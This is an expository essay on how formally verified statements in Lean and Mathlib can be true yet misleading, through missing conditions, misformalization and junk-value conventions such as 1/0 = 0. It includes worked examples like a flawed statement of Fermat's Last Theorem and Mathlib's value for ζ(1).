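# Formally true but misleading statements and the hidden conventions of formal mathematics libraries

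## What a proof checker certifies and what it leaves to the reader

A proof assistant is software that mechanically checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. People, and lately AI systems, use it to write definitions, statements and proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) lists some of the systems that mathematicians and computer scientists have built: Automath, HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq), Metamath, Mizar and Lean. Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years.

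A machine-checked proof is about the most reliable kind in mathematics. But it proves a sentence in a formal language, and the checker has no information about what the author meant by that sentence. So a formal statement can be true and correctly proved without being the theorem that its name or the accompanying paper describes. The cause is sometimes a slip, such as a missing condition, and sometimes a software convention that a newcomer would not guess, such as Lean's rule that 1/0 equals 0.

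Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013, while at Microsoft. In 2017, Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started the separate library that became Mathlib, now Lean's main human-reviewed mathematics library. By Hales's count, Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. People who prove new results in Lean can cite those theorems instead of proving them again, and they normally state their results using those definitions.

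### What the kernel checks

People usually prove theorems in Lean by writing a script of tactics, which are commands that work out the next piece of the argument. Lean runs the script, assembles an explicit proof object (often a very long one) and passes it to the kernel, a small component that, according to Lean's reference manual, "does nothing other than check proof terms". Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the system is designed this way so that nobody has to trust the tactics. A faulty tactic can at worst produce an object that the kernel rejects.

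According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, the kernel's acceptance of a proof means that the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the current file and the files it imports. The axioms are easy to inspect. One command prints every axiom a proof relies on, and a finished proof should need no more than Lean's three standard ones. The same command exposes any use of `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. Definitions are harder to inspect because no command can check whether a definition is the right one. According to the manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but "not whether it is the intended statement".

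Kernel bugs are a separate problem, and Lean has had at least one that affected soundness. The usual protection is to check the same proof with several independently written kernels, but this does not help establish what the statement means.

### Statement, definition and proof

Mathematicians use the word "theorem" loosely, for the claim and for the claim together with its proof. Lean keeps the two apart. A short example from DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, is Euclid's result that the primes never run out, which begins like this:

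```
theorem primes_unbounded (n : Nat) : ∃ p, Prime p ∧ p ≥ n := by
```

The text before `:= by` is the statement that for any natural number n there is a prime p at least as large as n, and the text after it is the proof. Lean finishes processing the statement before it starts processing the proof. *Theorems*, in The Lean Language Reference, explains that this order prevents an edit to the proof from accidentally changing the statement.

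A third kind of thing, the definition, attaches a name to an object, a property or a whole claim, and it needs no proof that the claim is true. A user can define a statement that 2 + 2 = 5, and Lean will accept the definition. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for people who believe they have verified a result, lists mistaking such a definition for a proof among the errors newcomers should avoid. Lean also doesn't check that a name describes what it is attached to, so, as the guidelines point out, anybody can write down something complicated, call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove it.

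### Fermat's Last Theorem with a zero in it

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has led a multi-year effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, gave a compact example in a November 2026 blog post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It is a definition that looks like Fermat's claim, and it amounts to this:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
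```

`Prop` marks this as a claim that may be true or false. The second line means that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. The code compiles, which shows only that it is grammatical and that its parts have compatible types.

The claim is false. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides are 0 and the inequality fails. It also fails whenever a = 0 and b = c, as in 0³ + 5³ = 5³. Wiles's theorem is unaffected because it concerns positive integers.

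The repair is to state the missing conditions:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c →
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The triples (0, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 5) no longer count, because the conditions on a and b exclude them. The condition on c is redundant but harmless, since if a and b are both positive, the left side is at least 2 and c = 0 cannot give a solution. A reader comparing a formal statement with a textbook constantly has to judge whether a difference in wording changes the claim.

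The same three conditions are in the final theorem of the complete Lean proof that the AI company Anthropic released in September 2026. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces that theorem. Mathlib builds its own version in three layers. The bottom layer defines the statement for any number system and any one exponent, and requires a, b and c to be nonzero. The next layer fixes the number system as the natural numbers, and the top layer extends the statement to every exponent from 3 up.

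Requiring the values to be nonzero is the right condition for Fermat's Last Theorem only in some number systems. According to Mathlib's documentation, the theorem stated this way is false for polynomials, because constants are polynomials too. With real coefficients, for example, 1, 1 and ∛2 are nonzero constants, and 1³ + 1³ = 2 = (∛2)³. Mathlib therefore includes a relaxed variant that disregards such solutions.

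Buzzard's faulty version is false, so no proof of it will ever compile, and anyone who tries to prove it will soon find out why. A proof that it is false would compile in a line or two, under a name that suggests a sensational result. But if a faulty statement happens to be true, the kernel will accept a valid proof of it, and the mistake may go unnoticed.

DeDeo and Duede retell such a case from the logician Jeremy Avigad. In an early attempt to formalize the law of quadratic reciprocity, a classical theorem about pairs of primes, no number satisfied the definition of "prime" in the proof assistant Isabelle. The proof followed the informal one, but the statement it established was vacuous, true only because its hypotheses could never all hold.

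### How far down a statement goes

Someone who read only the top line of that Isabelle theorem would have seen nothing wrong, because the fault was in a definition it relied on. The full formal statement therefore consists of the top line, every definition it uses, and every definition those use, down to the foundations.

The amount of reading this involves varies widely. Conjectures about integer sequences require relatively little. *OEIS Open* (2026), which studies how many such conjectures language models can prove, describes their risk of mistranslation as relatively low because they mostly need only integers and elementary operations. The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, requires much more. When Buzzard wrote, a proposed Lean version of its statement alone depended on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which did not yet contain the necessary geometry.

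His other example is the classification of finite simple groups, the long theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom announced a verified proof in Lean. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library. Around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He wrote that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

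That argument has some force, but a successful proof only rules out errors that would make the statement false. If a wrong definition had left a real sporadic group off the list, the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false, and no proof would exist. A definition that let too much onto the list, however, would leave the claim true but weaker and easier to prove.

### Faithful translation

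A formal statement is faithful if it means what its informal source means. A misformalization is an unfaithful formal statement that the software accepts. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements from Google DeepMind and others, sorts misformalizations by where the error arises. The translator may mistranslate a source that is accurate and explicit. The source may be accurate but leave something unsaid, as informal texts often do with trivial cases. Or the source itself may be wrong.

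The missing condition in the Fermat example could fall under either of the first two descriptions. Someone who started from "positive integers" and forgot about zero mistranslated the statement, but someone who started from "no nontrivial solutions" had to work out what "nontrivial" covers and got it wrong.

One proposed mathematical test for faithfulness, from *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026), counts a candidate formalization as faithful if it can be proved equivalent to nearly all the formal versions that competent mathematicians would accept. Taken literally, this test accepts far too much, because any two proved statements are provably equivalent. Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved, so "2 + 2 = 4" would pass as a translation of it. The paper's software avoids this problem in practice by allowing only a small set of tactics and 30 seconds for each attempt, which is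 too little to reprove Fermat's Last Theorem, but its verdict then depends on what a short search happens to find.

In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025) more cautiously separate equivalence in meaning from a "validation criterion", which a computer can apply but which only approximates that equivalence. This distinction seems right, because somebody still has to read the informal sentence and decide whether the formal statement means the same thing.

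The question has become pressing because of autoformalization, the translation of informal mathematics into a formal language by an AI system. The term dates from 2018 and covers two tasks, writing a formal statement and finding a proof of it, which the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (2026) rightly treat separately. The kernel can check a proof of any length without human help, but it cannot check whether the formal statement correctly translates the informal one.

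AI has quickly become better at writing formal proofs. In September 2025, according to Hales, Math Inc. still needed people to step in whenever its AI got stuck on the prime number theorem. A year later, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem largely on its own in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

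A reader can know what the proof establishes without reading its 13 million lines. Anthropic ran a comparator, a tool that tests whether a proof establishes exactly a given statement using only permitted axioms, and it confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. That statement is a few lines long, and Mathlib's maintainers had already checked it. For a theorem that Mathlib does not state, the Lean community's guidelines recommend that a Lean expert confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

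### Three ways to fall short of the paper

Three things can still be wrong with a paper that is reported as checked in Lean, and they need different remedies.

The formal statement may differ from what its author intended, as in Buzzard's Fermat and the Isabelle primes. The first of four questions Buzzard would ask about any such code is whether the statement matches the intention.

A formal statement may also be faithful to a result in the paper other than the main one. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. One is a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. Buzzard found that the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which he calls an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more. The Lean statement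 correctly formalizes Corollary 5.4, but it would be a mistake to treat the conjecture as verified.

Finally, the formal proof may differ from the proof in the paper. DeDeo and Duede illustrate this with a botched version of Euclid's argument. Suppose that N is the largest prime. Multiplying the numbers from 2 to N together and adding one gives a number that is not divisible by any of them. The mistake is to conclude that this number must be a prime larger than N, since N = 5 gives 121, which is 11 × 11. Euclid's theorem has a correct formal proof in every major system, but that proof doesn't make the botched argument valid. A verified theorem shows that the conclusion holds, but not necessarily that the paper's argument for it works, which is often what a referee wants to know.

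The Fermat proof has similar differences. It follows a simplified version of Wiles's argument, from an exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. Asher used AI agents to compare selected parts of the code with the literature, with a second agent challenging the first's findings. A central step is proving that certain elliptic curves are "modular". The exposition defines this through geometric maps between curves, whereas the Lean code requires a match between two lists of numbers, one attached to the curve and one to a special function called a modular form. Mathematicians know how the two descriptions connect, but Asher did not locate a proof of the connection in the code. He found no mathematical error in any of the differences he investigated, and Fermat's Last Theorem stands either way. The difference would matter if someone cited the code's modularity result on its own, because readers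 would then rely on that statement and have to check what "modular" means in it.

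## Why libraries give every expression a value

A reader who checks the definitions behind a Lean statement may not think to look up the slash in a/b. In Lean, it means ordinary division when b is nonzero and gives 0 when b is zero. The convention is older than Lean. When Manfred Kerber asked on the Isabelle mailing list why 1/0 is 0 in Isabelle, its creator, Lawrence Paulson, answered that he had arrived at n/0 = 0 while developing arithmetic in the first logic that Isabelle supported. Others have since noticed that the rule is convenient, and quite a few proof assistants now use it.

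### Total functions

Every expression in Lean has a type, such as ℕ for the natural numbers or ℝ for the real numbers. Division of reals has the type ℝ → ℝ → ℝ, meaning it takes two reals and returns a real. Functions in Lean are total, which means they return a value for every input of their type. Zero is a real number, so 1/0 is a valid expression and denotes some real number. Functions are also total in the logics of Isabelle/HOL (the usual version of Isabelle) and Rocq. Mukesh Tiwari asked in *Division and Mod by 0* why Rocq's library contains the lemma a/0 = 0 for integers, and the answer was that nobody can construct a partially defined function in Rocq, so the definition had to cover division by zero in some way.

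Stopping with an error at 1/0, as a programmer might expect, would not settle what the expression denotes. A program crashes only when it runs, and people mostly prove things about expressions in Lean without running them. Replying to Inoue (2025) in *Lean does not panic when division by zero*, Kenny Lau pointed out that if a number f is defined as an instruction to crash, one can still prove f = f in Lean, because the proof never runs f.

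The authors of a library can change the type of the inputs, change the type of the output, or keep the simple type and live with some value at zero. For real division, Lean's notation for the possible types is roughly this:

```
ℝ → ℝ → ℝ                      -- some value, even at zero
ℝ → (b : ℝ) → b ≠ 0 → ℝ        -- a proof as third argument
ℝ → ℝ → Option ℝ               -- a real number or nothing
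```

With the first type, a library can either fix the value at zero or leave it unspecified. A fifth design replaces the logic with one in which an expression may have no value.

### One fraction in five designs

In *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions* (2025), Axel Boldt reported "intense pain in my heart" when he learned Lean's conventions from a textbook. Jireh Loreaux, a Mathlib contributor, suggested that he try writing 1/((2/3) + (4/5)) without those conventions. The expression equals 15/22, and none of its three divisions is by zero.

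With a default value, the user types the fraction as it stands and has nothing to prove.

When division takes a proof argument, the user must prove that 3, 5 and 2/3 + 4/5 are nonzero, and the last of these expressions already contains two proofs. Mathlib offers a division of this sort, written /ₚ, and Loreaux posted a version of the fraction that uses it. Even after he had set Lean up to accept numerals such as 3 and 5 as nonzero, the outer denominator needed a separate proof. Dominic Mulligan (2015), in *618*, described how Agda tries to infer the proof, so that the user has to supply it only when inference fails. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, traces the idea back to Nicolaas de Bruijn's AUTOMATH. De Bruijn soon found that x/y must not depend on which proof of y ≠ 0 the user supplies, and systems of this kind have needed a rule to that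 effect ever since.

An option type makes 2/3 either a number in a wrapper or the value "none". Addition then has to work on wrapped values, and everything that uses the sum has to unwrap it. Lau tried to write 0 < √(1 + √2) this way and found that even the "less than" sign would need a new definition. Linus Tang (2025), in *Unsatisfying conventions?*, asked why Mathlib does not let a derivative take the extra value "undefined" where it does not exist. Loreaux replied that nobody could then differentiate twice, because differentiation takes a real-valued function and would no longer return one. Getting a real-valued function back takes a second definition that requires a proof of differentiability as an argument, so users would still have to supply proofs.

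Option types don't get rid of strange theorems either. Under Mathlib's partial subtraction on the natural numbers, 2 − 3 has no value. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* proves that this missing value equals infinity, which is possible because Mathlib builds "a natural number or nothing" and "a natural number or infinity" in the same way.

A more honest-sounding alternative to choosing 0 is to leave the value unspecified. Isabelle has a constant called `undefined` in every type; in the reals, it is some fixed number that nobody can identify. René Thiemann, answering Kerber, worked out the consequences of setting x/0 to this constant. The rule (b/c)·a = (b·a)/c would then need the condition c ≠ 0, and 5/0 = 2/0 would still be provable because both sides would be the same unknown number. Preventing this would require the unknown number to depend on the numerator.

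In *Opaque junk values for partial functions* (2023), Niels Voss proposed something similar for Lean, where an "opaque" definition hides its value from proofs. Gabriel Ebner objected that if all functions shared one hidden value, x / 0 would be provably equal to x mod 0. Separate hidden values for each function would avoid this, but (a/b)² + 1 > 0 would remain provable for every b, because a/0 would still be a number. Paulson gives another example of how unspecified values behave. If α is defined as the natural number less than 0, then in a logic like Isabelle's, α also equals the smallest even prime above 2 and the smallest exponent for which Fermat's Last Theorem fails, because no number fits any of these descriptions and the logic gives all three the same value.

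The remaining design is a free logic, in which 1/0 is a term without a value and one can prove or disprove that a term is defined. IMPS, a proof assistant that William Farmer and colleagues built in the 1990s, uses such a logic. This design is probably the closest of the five to what mathematicians mean when they call 1/0 undefined. Its drawback is that x = x typically holds only once x is known to be defined, and users generally have to show that every part of a large expression is defined. Paulson thinks that such logics never caught on because they are tiresome to use, though he also allows that people who care about definedness may prefer proof arguments.

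Loeffler and Stoll (2025) note in *Formalizing Zeta and L-Functions in Lean* that Lean, Rocq and Isabelle all have 1/0 = 0. For an operation with no natural neutral value, such as the limit of a sequence, Paulson instead describes a design that leaves the value unspecified. Constructive mathematics also needs a different design for division of real numbers, because the definition "0 if b = 0, otherwise the quotient" assumes that b either is or is not zero, which cannot be assumed in constructive mathematics.

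### Why nothing breaks

Boldt worried that someone could divide by zero deep inside a long proof without Lean reporting an error. Many trick proofs that 2 = 1 rely on such a step. Let a = b. Then (a − b)(a + b) = (a − b)b, since both sides are 0. Cancelling a − b gives a + b = b, so 2 = 1 when a = b = 1. In Lean, the cancellation law has a guard, a hypothesis that keeps an expression inside its ordinary domain. Here the guard is a − b ≠ 0, which nobody can prove because a = b. Dividing both sides by a − b instead gives 0 = 0, because Lean defines any number divided by zero as 0.

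The ordinary axioms for real numbers guarantee an inverse only for nonzero numbers, so defining an inverse for 0 doesn't contradict them. Paulson calls the definition conservative because it introduces a new operation but proves nothing new about the old ones. Any theorem whose statement does not mention division is therefore as safe as before. Eric Wieser, in the discussion with Voss, suggested imagining that the proof begins by defining a private operation, "Lean division", with x/0 = 0. Division by zero then matters only if it occurs in the theorem's statement, not in its proof.

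The payoff is that many identities lose their guards. Take

(a + b)/c = a/c + b/c.

Lean defines division by zero to be 0, so the rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds for every c. If c is nonzero, this is ordinary algebra. If c = 0, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0 + 0. The rule (a/b)(c/d) = (ac)/(bd) also holds for all values, since a zero in either denominator makes both sides 0. But a/a = 1 fails at a = 0, because 0/0 is 0, so that theorem still requires a ≠ 0.

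This also explains why the default is 0 and not, say, 37. If x/0 were 37 for every x, then at c = 0 the left side of the first identity would be 37 and the right side 74. The inverse of 0 must also be 0 if inverting a number twice should always return the original number. If it were some nonzero number r, inverting 0 twice would give 1/r, which is not 0. A 2014 report from the University of Amsterdam, *Division by Zero and Abstract Data Types*, likewise defends 1/0 as a harmless expression and 0 as a useful value for it.

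Lean's rules for division are safe only when used together, however. If a program combines Lean's 0/0 = 0 with the school rule x/x = 1, without requiring x to be nonzero, it can derive 1 = 0. In *Norm num and junk values*, Darylgolden (2026) describes building a tool outside Lean that searched for simpler forms of trigonometric expressions and used Lean for the arithmetic. The tool kept reducing nonzero expressions to 0. Lean's step from 0/0 to 0 was correct, as Henrik Böving explained, and the error had to lie in an earlier step that could not have been proved in Lean.

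### Mathlib's conventions

Lean users call an output such as the 0 in 1/0 = 0 a junk value, and Mathlib has many of them. The guards in the last column restore the ordinary meaning.

| Operation | Case outside the ordinary domain | Value in Mathlib | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division a/b in a field | b = 0 | 0 | b ≠ 0 |
| Subtraction a − b of natural numbers | b > a | 0 | b ≤ a |
| Real square root √x | x < 0 | 0 | x ≥ 0 |
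| Real logarithm log x | x < 0 | log of −x | x > 0 |
| Real logarithm log x | x = 0 | 0 | x > 0 |
| Derivative of f at x | f is not differentiable at x | 0 | f is differentiable at x |
| Integral of f | f is not integrable | 0 | f is integrable |
| Infinite sum of real or complex terms | the sum does not converge absolutely | 0 | the sum converges absolutely |
| Supremum of a set of reals | the set is empty or has no upper bound | 0 | the set is nonempty and bounded above |
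| Cardinality as a natural number | the set is infinite | 0 | the set is finite |
| Dimension as a natural number | the space is infinite-dimensional | 0 | the dimension is finite |

For some convergent series, the infinite-sum operation in the table does not return the limit. The series 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … converges to π/4, but not absolutely, so Mathlib's operation returns 0 for it. Mathlib also contains a theorem that the partial sums converge to π/4.

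Subtraction is the row most likely to mislead a reader, because the notation looks so ordinary. Lean's *Natural numbers* page gives 5 − 10 = 0 as an example. Oliver Nash's example is harder to spot, and Srinivas (2023), in *junk values*, took a moment to understand it. Lean accepts 12³ − (10³ + 9³) = 0 by plain calculation. The numbers are 1728 and 1729, so the true difference is −1, which is not a natural number.

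The logarithm is the only entry whose default is not always 0, and it shows how people choose these values. With log(−x) = log x, the rule log(xy) = log x + log y holds for all nonzero x and y, not only positive ones. Joseph Myers noticed that a series of Mathlib's real functions return the real part of the corresponding complex function when the input is outside their usual domain. For example, the square root of −1 is i, whose real part is 0, and the logarithm of −2 is log 2 + πi, whose real part is log 2.

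Some defaults are too useful to be called "junk". By Lagrange's theorem, the size of any subgroup of a finite group divides the size of the group. If infinite groups have size 0, the theorem holds without the finiteness condition, because every natural number divides 0. Kyle Miller gave a tidier example. For any element g of a group, the whole numbers n for which gⁿ is the identity are exactly the multiples of a single number. That number is the order of g when the order is finite and 0 when it is infinite, which matches Mathlib's convention.

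Mathlib guarantees few of these values. Its definition of a field does require 0⁻¹ = 0, but Kevin Buzzard recalled in his thread *guaranteed junk value* (Buzzard, 2024) that the square root of −1 had changed at least once. He started the thread because he had begun a power series at n = 0 when the textbook began at n = 1, and the extra term vanished only because Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors. Mario Carneiro thought that the right default is the one that makes the most nice theorems true, so each such use makes a value "a little less junk". In the discussion opened by *Documenting lean pitfalls* (Voss, 2025), Alex Meiburg called for an index of junk values and submitted a test file that records many of them. No such list can be complete, since anyone can add a new definition with its own default.

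### How ζ(1) came to be about −0.98

A default value can also pass through a chain of definitions and produce a number that nobody chose. The best-known example is the Riemann zeta function. For a complex number s with real part above 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and the function extends smoothly to every complex number except 1. It has a pole at 1, meaning that ζ(s) grows without bound as s approaches 1, so ordinary mathematics leaves ζ(1) undefined. Loeffler and Stoll traced how Mathlib's definitions nevertheless give it a value.

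Mathlib builds the function in three steps. The first defines a function Λ₀(s) as an integral that is finite for every s, including 1. The second and third are

Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s),

ζ(s) = A(s) · Λ(s), where A(s) = π^(s/2) / Γ(s/2).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial, and Γ(1/2) = √π. (Mathlib also makes a correction at s = 0, which does not matter here.)

The term 1/(1 − s) should produce the pole at s = 1, but in Lean its value there is 1/0 = 0, so Λ(1) = Λ₀(1) − 1. The factor A(1) is √π/√π = 1, so Mathlib's ζ(1) is also Λ₀(1) − 1.

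The number Λ₀(1) has nothing to do with conventions. Mathlib's *Asymptotics of ζ s as s → 1 or s → 0* notes that the formula for it is mathematically meaningful, unlike the one for ζ(1). To find it, take s close to 1 but not equal to it, so that everything is ordinary mathematics. Since −1/(1 − s) is the same as 1/(s − 1), the definitions give

ζ(s) − A(s)/(s − 1) = A(s) · (Λ₀(s) − 1/s).

As s approaches 1, the right side approaches Λ₀(1) − 1, which is the number wanted. For the left side, the standard fact is that ζ(s) equals 1/(s − 1) + γ plus an error that vanishes as s approaches 1. Here γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. Substituting, the left side becomes

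γ − (A(s) − 1)/(s − 1)

plus the vanishing error. Because A(1) = 1, the fraction is a difference quotient, and its limit is the derivative A′(1). So Mathlib's ζ(1) is γ − A′(1).

The derivative is easiest through logarithms. Since A(1) = 1, A′(1) is also the derivative at 1 of

log A(s) = (s/2) log π − log Γ(s/2).

That derivative is ½ log π − ½ ψ(½), where ψ is the derivative of log Γ, and a known formula gives ψ(½) = −γ − log 4. Hence A′(1) = ½(γ + log 4π), and

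ζ(1) = γ − ½(γ + log 4π) = ½(γ − log 4π) ≈ −0.98.

Loeffler and Stoll had reason to go to this trouble, because Loeffler's first announced Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude s = 1, so it would have been trivially false if the junk value there had turned out to be 0.

The value of ζ(1) in Mathlib depends on how somebody happened to write the second step of the definition. The sum 1/s + 1/(1 − s) equals the single fraction 1/(s(1 − s)) except at 0 and 1. At s = 1, Lean's division makes the sum 1 + 0 = 1 and the fraction 1/0 = 0. A definition that used the fraction would agree with Mathlib's wherever ζ has an ordinary value, but it would make ζ(1) equal to Λ₀(1), about 0.02, which is as uninformative about the zeta function as Mathlib's value.

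Defaults propagate in more elementary settings too. Floris van Doorn gave the example of the supremum of all real numbers below −3, which should be −3. Lean's indexed notation for it nests two suprema. The outer one runs over all real x, and the inner one runs over the proofs that x < −3. For x = 5 no such proof exists, so the inner supremum is taken over an empty set and defaults to 0. The outer supremum then includes this 0, and the answer is 0.

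### The dispute over junk values

Buzzard made the case for the defaults in a 2020 FAQ on division by zero, which Lean users still link when a newcomer objects. He argued that mathematicians do not divide by zero, so in practice they never notice that Lean's division differs from theirs. He had some sympathy for the other side, and a few days before the FAQ he had asked in a chat thread titled *37* whether mathematicians could have a division that returns something called "junk" at zero. He also suggested in the FAQ that the particular value hardly matters, though he later said he had known this was not quite accurate.

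The practical argument for defaults is that they let users postpone work. Loreaux told Tang that they move the burden from writing an expression to proving things about it. Some theorems never need the guard, and for the others the user supplies it once, when applying the theorem. Michael Rothgang faces the alternative in formalizing differential geometry, where the maps are meaningful only on part of a space. He spends much of his time proving again and again that a point lies in the right part. Nash called the superiority of junk values an empirical observation, and hoped that a new foundational idea might one day allow the same delay without them.

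Reid Barton disputed that observation. He argued that a user nearly always needs to know why an expression is well defined, and that if the function takes that proof as an argument, later automation can find it. Johan Commelin answered that anyone can state the same fact separately. Barton replied that this helps only nearby automation, and he remained fairly convinced that "the mathlib wisdom on this is just wrong". At least one good example, supplied by Wieser, supports Barton. Mathlib has a function for adding an element to a finite set that requires a proof that the element is new, and it gives a cleaner rule for sums than the ordinary function. But Wieser added that functions of this kind often need two versions of each lemma. Neither side could compare Mathlib with a library of the same size built the other way.

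Patrick Johnson's objection was about trust. He argued that if the value of 1/0 is harmless because mathematicians never use it, then a false axiom should be harmless too, because mathematicians never prove wrong theorems. The comparison fails because a false axiom lets one prove anything, while 1/0 = 0 only gives the slash a slightly unexpected meaning. His broader complaint, that a proof assistant should adapt to mathematicians and not the reverse, is harder to answer. Carneiro, who called this an irreconcilable difference of opinion, wants the best way to communicate mathematics to a computer and thinks people may eventually drop the habits of paper mathematics.

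Programmers have a similar worry. Srinivas pointed out that if a function doesn't require a proof that its inputs are good, nothing forces anyone to provide one later. Commelin replied that in Mathlib the obligation does exist, because theorems depend on other theorems about each definition, and those would fail if the definition were bad. This is a good defence of Mathlib's own definitions, but a much weaker one for a headline theorem, the main result that a paper or code release claims. Often nothing else depends on that theorem yet, so a missing guard can go unnoticed.

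In the 2026 discussion, James Hanson called Lean's acceptance of 1/0 without a warning "a fundamental UX failure". He contrasted it with what happens when a user asks for item 5 of a three-item list, where Lean rejects the request and suggests four ways to fix it. He wanted at least a warning for 1/0. Thomas Murrills, who otherwise defended the defaults, agreed that Lean's calculation tools could issue one. Violeta Hernández wanted any such warning off by default, since there are legitimate reasons to prove theorems about junk values in Mathlib, and Wieser thought a separate checking program should handle it. Such a warning would catch a literal 1/0, but not the more likely mistake of writing 1/x in a statement and forgetting that x might be zero.

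Critics who want real support for partial functions can already build some of it. Trebor Huang asked whether Lean can express that √(x/(x − 1)) is defined exactly when x ≤ 0 or x > 1. Mathlib's usual square root and division cannot express this in any useful sense, because both always return a value. Lau answered with versions of the two operations that include their domains, and proved the claim in a couple of lines. Yury Kudryashov, another Mathlib contributor, would like a whole library of this kind built on Mathlib, with a tool that translates its statements back into ordinary Mathlib ones for proof. He said he had no time to write it, and that almost any project to formalize a nice theorem mattered more.

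## How conventions change what a statement says

When a mathematician writes f′(0) = 0, readers assume that f has a derivative at 0, although the formula doesn't mention it. Farmer (2009) considers this a benefit of ordinary practice because leaving such conditions implicit keeps statements short. John Harrison observes in *Partial functions and undefined terms* that mathematicians filter out troublesome degenerate cases, perhaps without noticing. In Lean, f′(0) = 0 means only that Mathlib's derivative function returns 0 for f at 0, which it also does whenever f has no derivative there.

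### A test for junk values

Readers can put the missing condition back themselves. Where a statement contains

f(t) = v,

they can replace it with

t lies in the domain of f, and f(t) = v.

If the domain condition follows from the theorem's hypotheses, the two versions are equivalent and no junk value is involved. In a theorem about a/b, for example, the hypothesis b > 0 implies the domain condition b ≠ 0. If no hypothesis rules out b = 0, the reader should work out what the statement means in that case.

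In a nested expression, the input to every operation has to be in that operation's domain. The expression √(1/x − 1) requires x ≠ 0 for the division and 1/x − 1 ≥ 0 for the root, so 0 < x ≤ 1. *A Completeness Proof for A Regular Predicate Logic with Undefined Truth Value* (2021) gives a recursive algorithm that builds this kind of domain condition for any term or formula.

The test works the same way for < and ≤, but "not equal" needs care. *Andrews' Type Theory with Undefinedness* (Farmer, 2014) formalizes the traditional approach, in which a basic claim about an undefined term is false. So 1/0 = 5 is false, which makes 1/0 ≠ 5 true. In the 2021 logic, neither 1/0 = 5 nor 1/0 ≠ 5 holds, and the formula is undefined instead. This stricter reading is safer for checking Lean theorems, and it amounts to requiring that t lies in the domain and f(t) ≠ v. For example, Lean can prove ζ(1) ≠ 0, but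 only because the junk value there is about −0.98.

### Four false claims that Lean accepts

The earlier example, 12³ − (10³ + 9³) = 0 over the natural numbers, subtracts 1729 from 1728. This is outside the ordinary domain of subtraction, which requires the second number to be no larger than the first. In the discussion that Srinivas started, Kyle Miller pointed out that Lean can confirm this in one line by proving 12³ < 10³ + 9³. Natural subtraction in Lean gives 0 exactly when the second number is at least as large as the first, so the equation means that 12³ is at most 10³ + 9³, and the default makes a false equation true. Anyone who wrote Fermat's equation as cⁿ − (aⁿ + bⁿ) = 0 would get a "solution" from 9, 10 and 12 with n = 3.

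The harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, but Mathlib's infinite sum of these real numbers is 0. The series fails the domain condition, which is absolute convergence, so the default value of 0 again makes a false claim true. Lean can also prove that the harmonic series adds up to at most 1, and this is harder to spot than a sum of 0 because an upper bound looks reasonable. A bound on an infinite sum therefore does not show that the series converges unless the theorem states convergence separately. Another remedy is to change the type to Mathlib's nonnegative real numbers with infinity added, where the sum is infinity.

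The function |x| isn't differentiable at 0, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1. The statement "the derivative of |x| at 0 is 0" therefore fails the test, and it is another false claim that the default makes true. The value 0 is the average of the two slopes only by coincidence. The function |x| + x has slopes 0 and 2 on either side of 0, and Mathlib's derivative there is still 0. This function also breaks the sum rule, because Mathlib's derivatives of |x| and x at 0 are 0 and 1, but the derivative of their sum is 0, not 1. So the sum rule for derivatives needs a guard, although the one for fractions does not. In the same discussion, Tyler Josephson quoted a peer reviewer who had been "upset", in a scientific way, by an undefined derivative set to 0, but whom Buzzard's blog post had reconciled to it.

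The constant function 1 has an infinite integral over the real line, but Mathlib gives the integral as 0 because the function isn't integrable. "The integral is 0" is therefore another false claim that becomes true. Familiar rules about integrals fail unless they include extra hypotheses, such as integrability. For example, a function that equals 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 elsewhere is never larger than the constant function 1, yet its integral is 1 and the constant function's is 0. The constant function 1 also breaks the rule that a nonnegative function with integral 0 is zero almost everywhere.

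### When the default reverses a true claim

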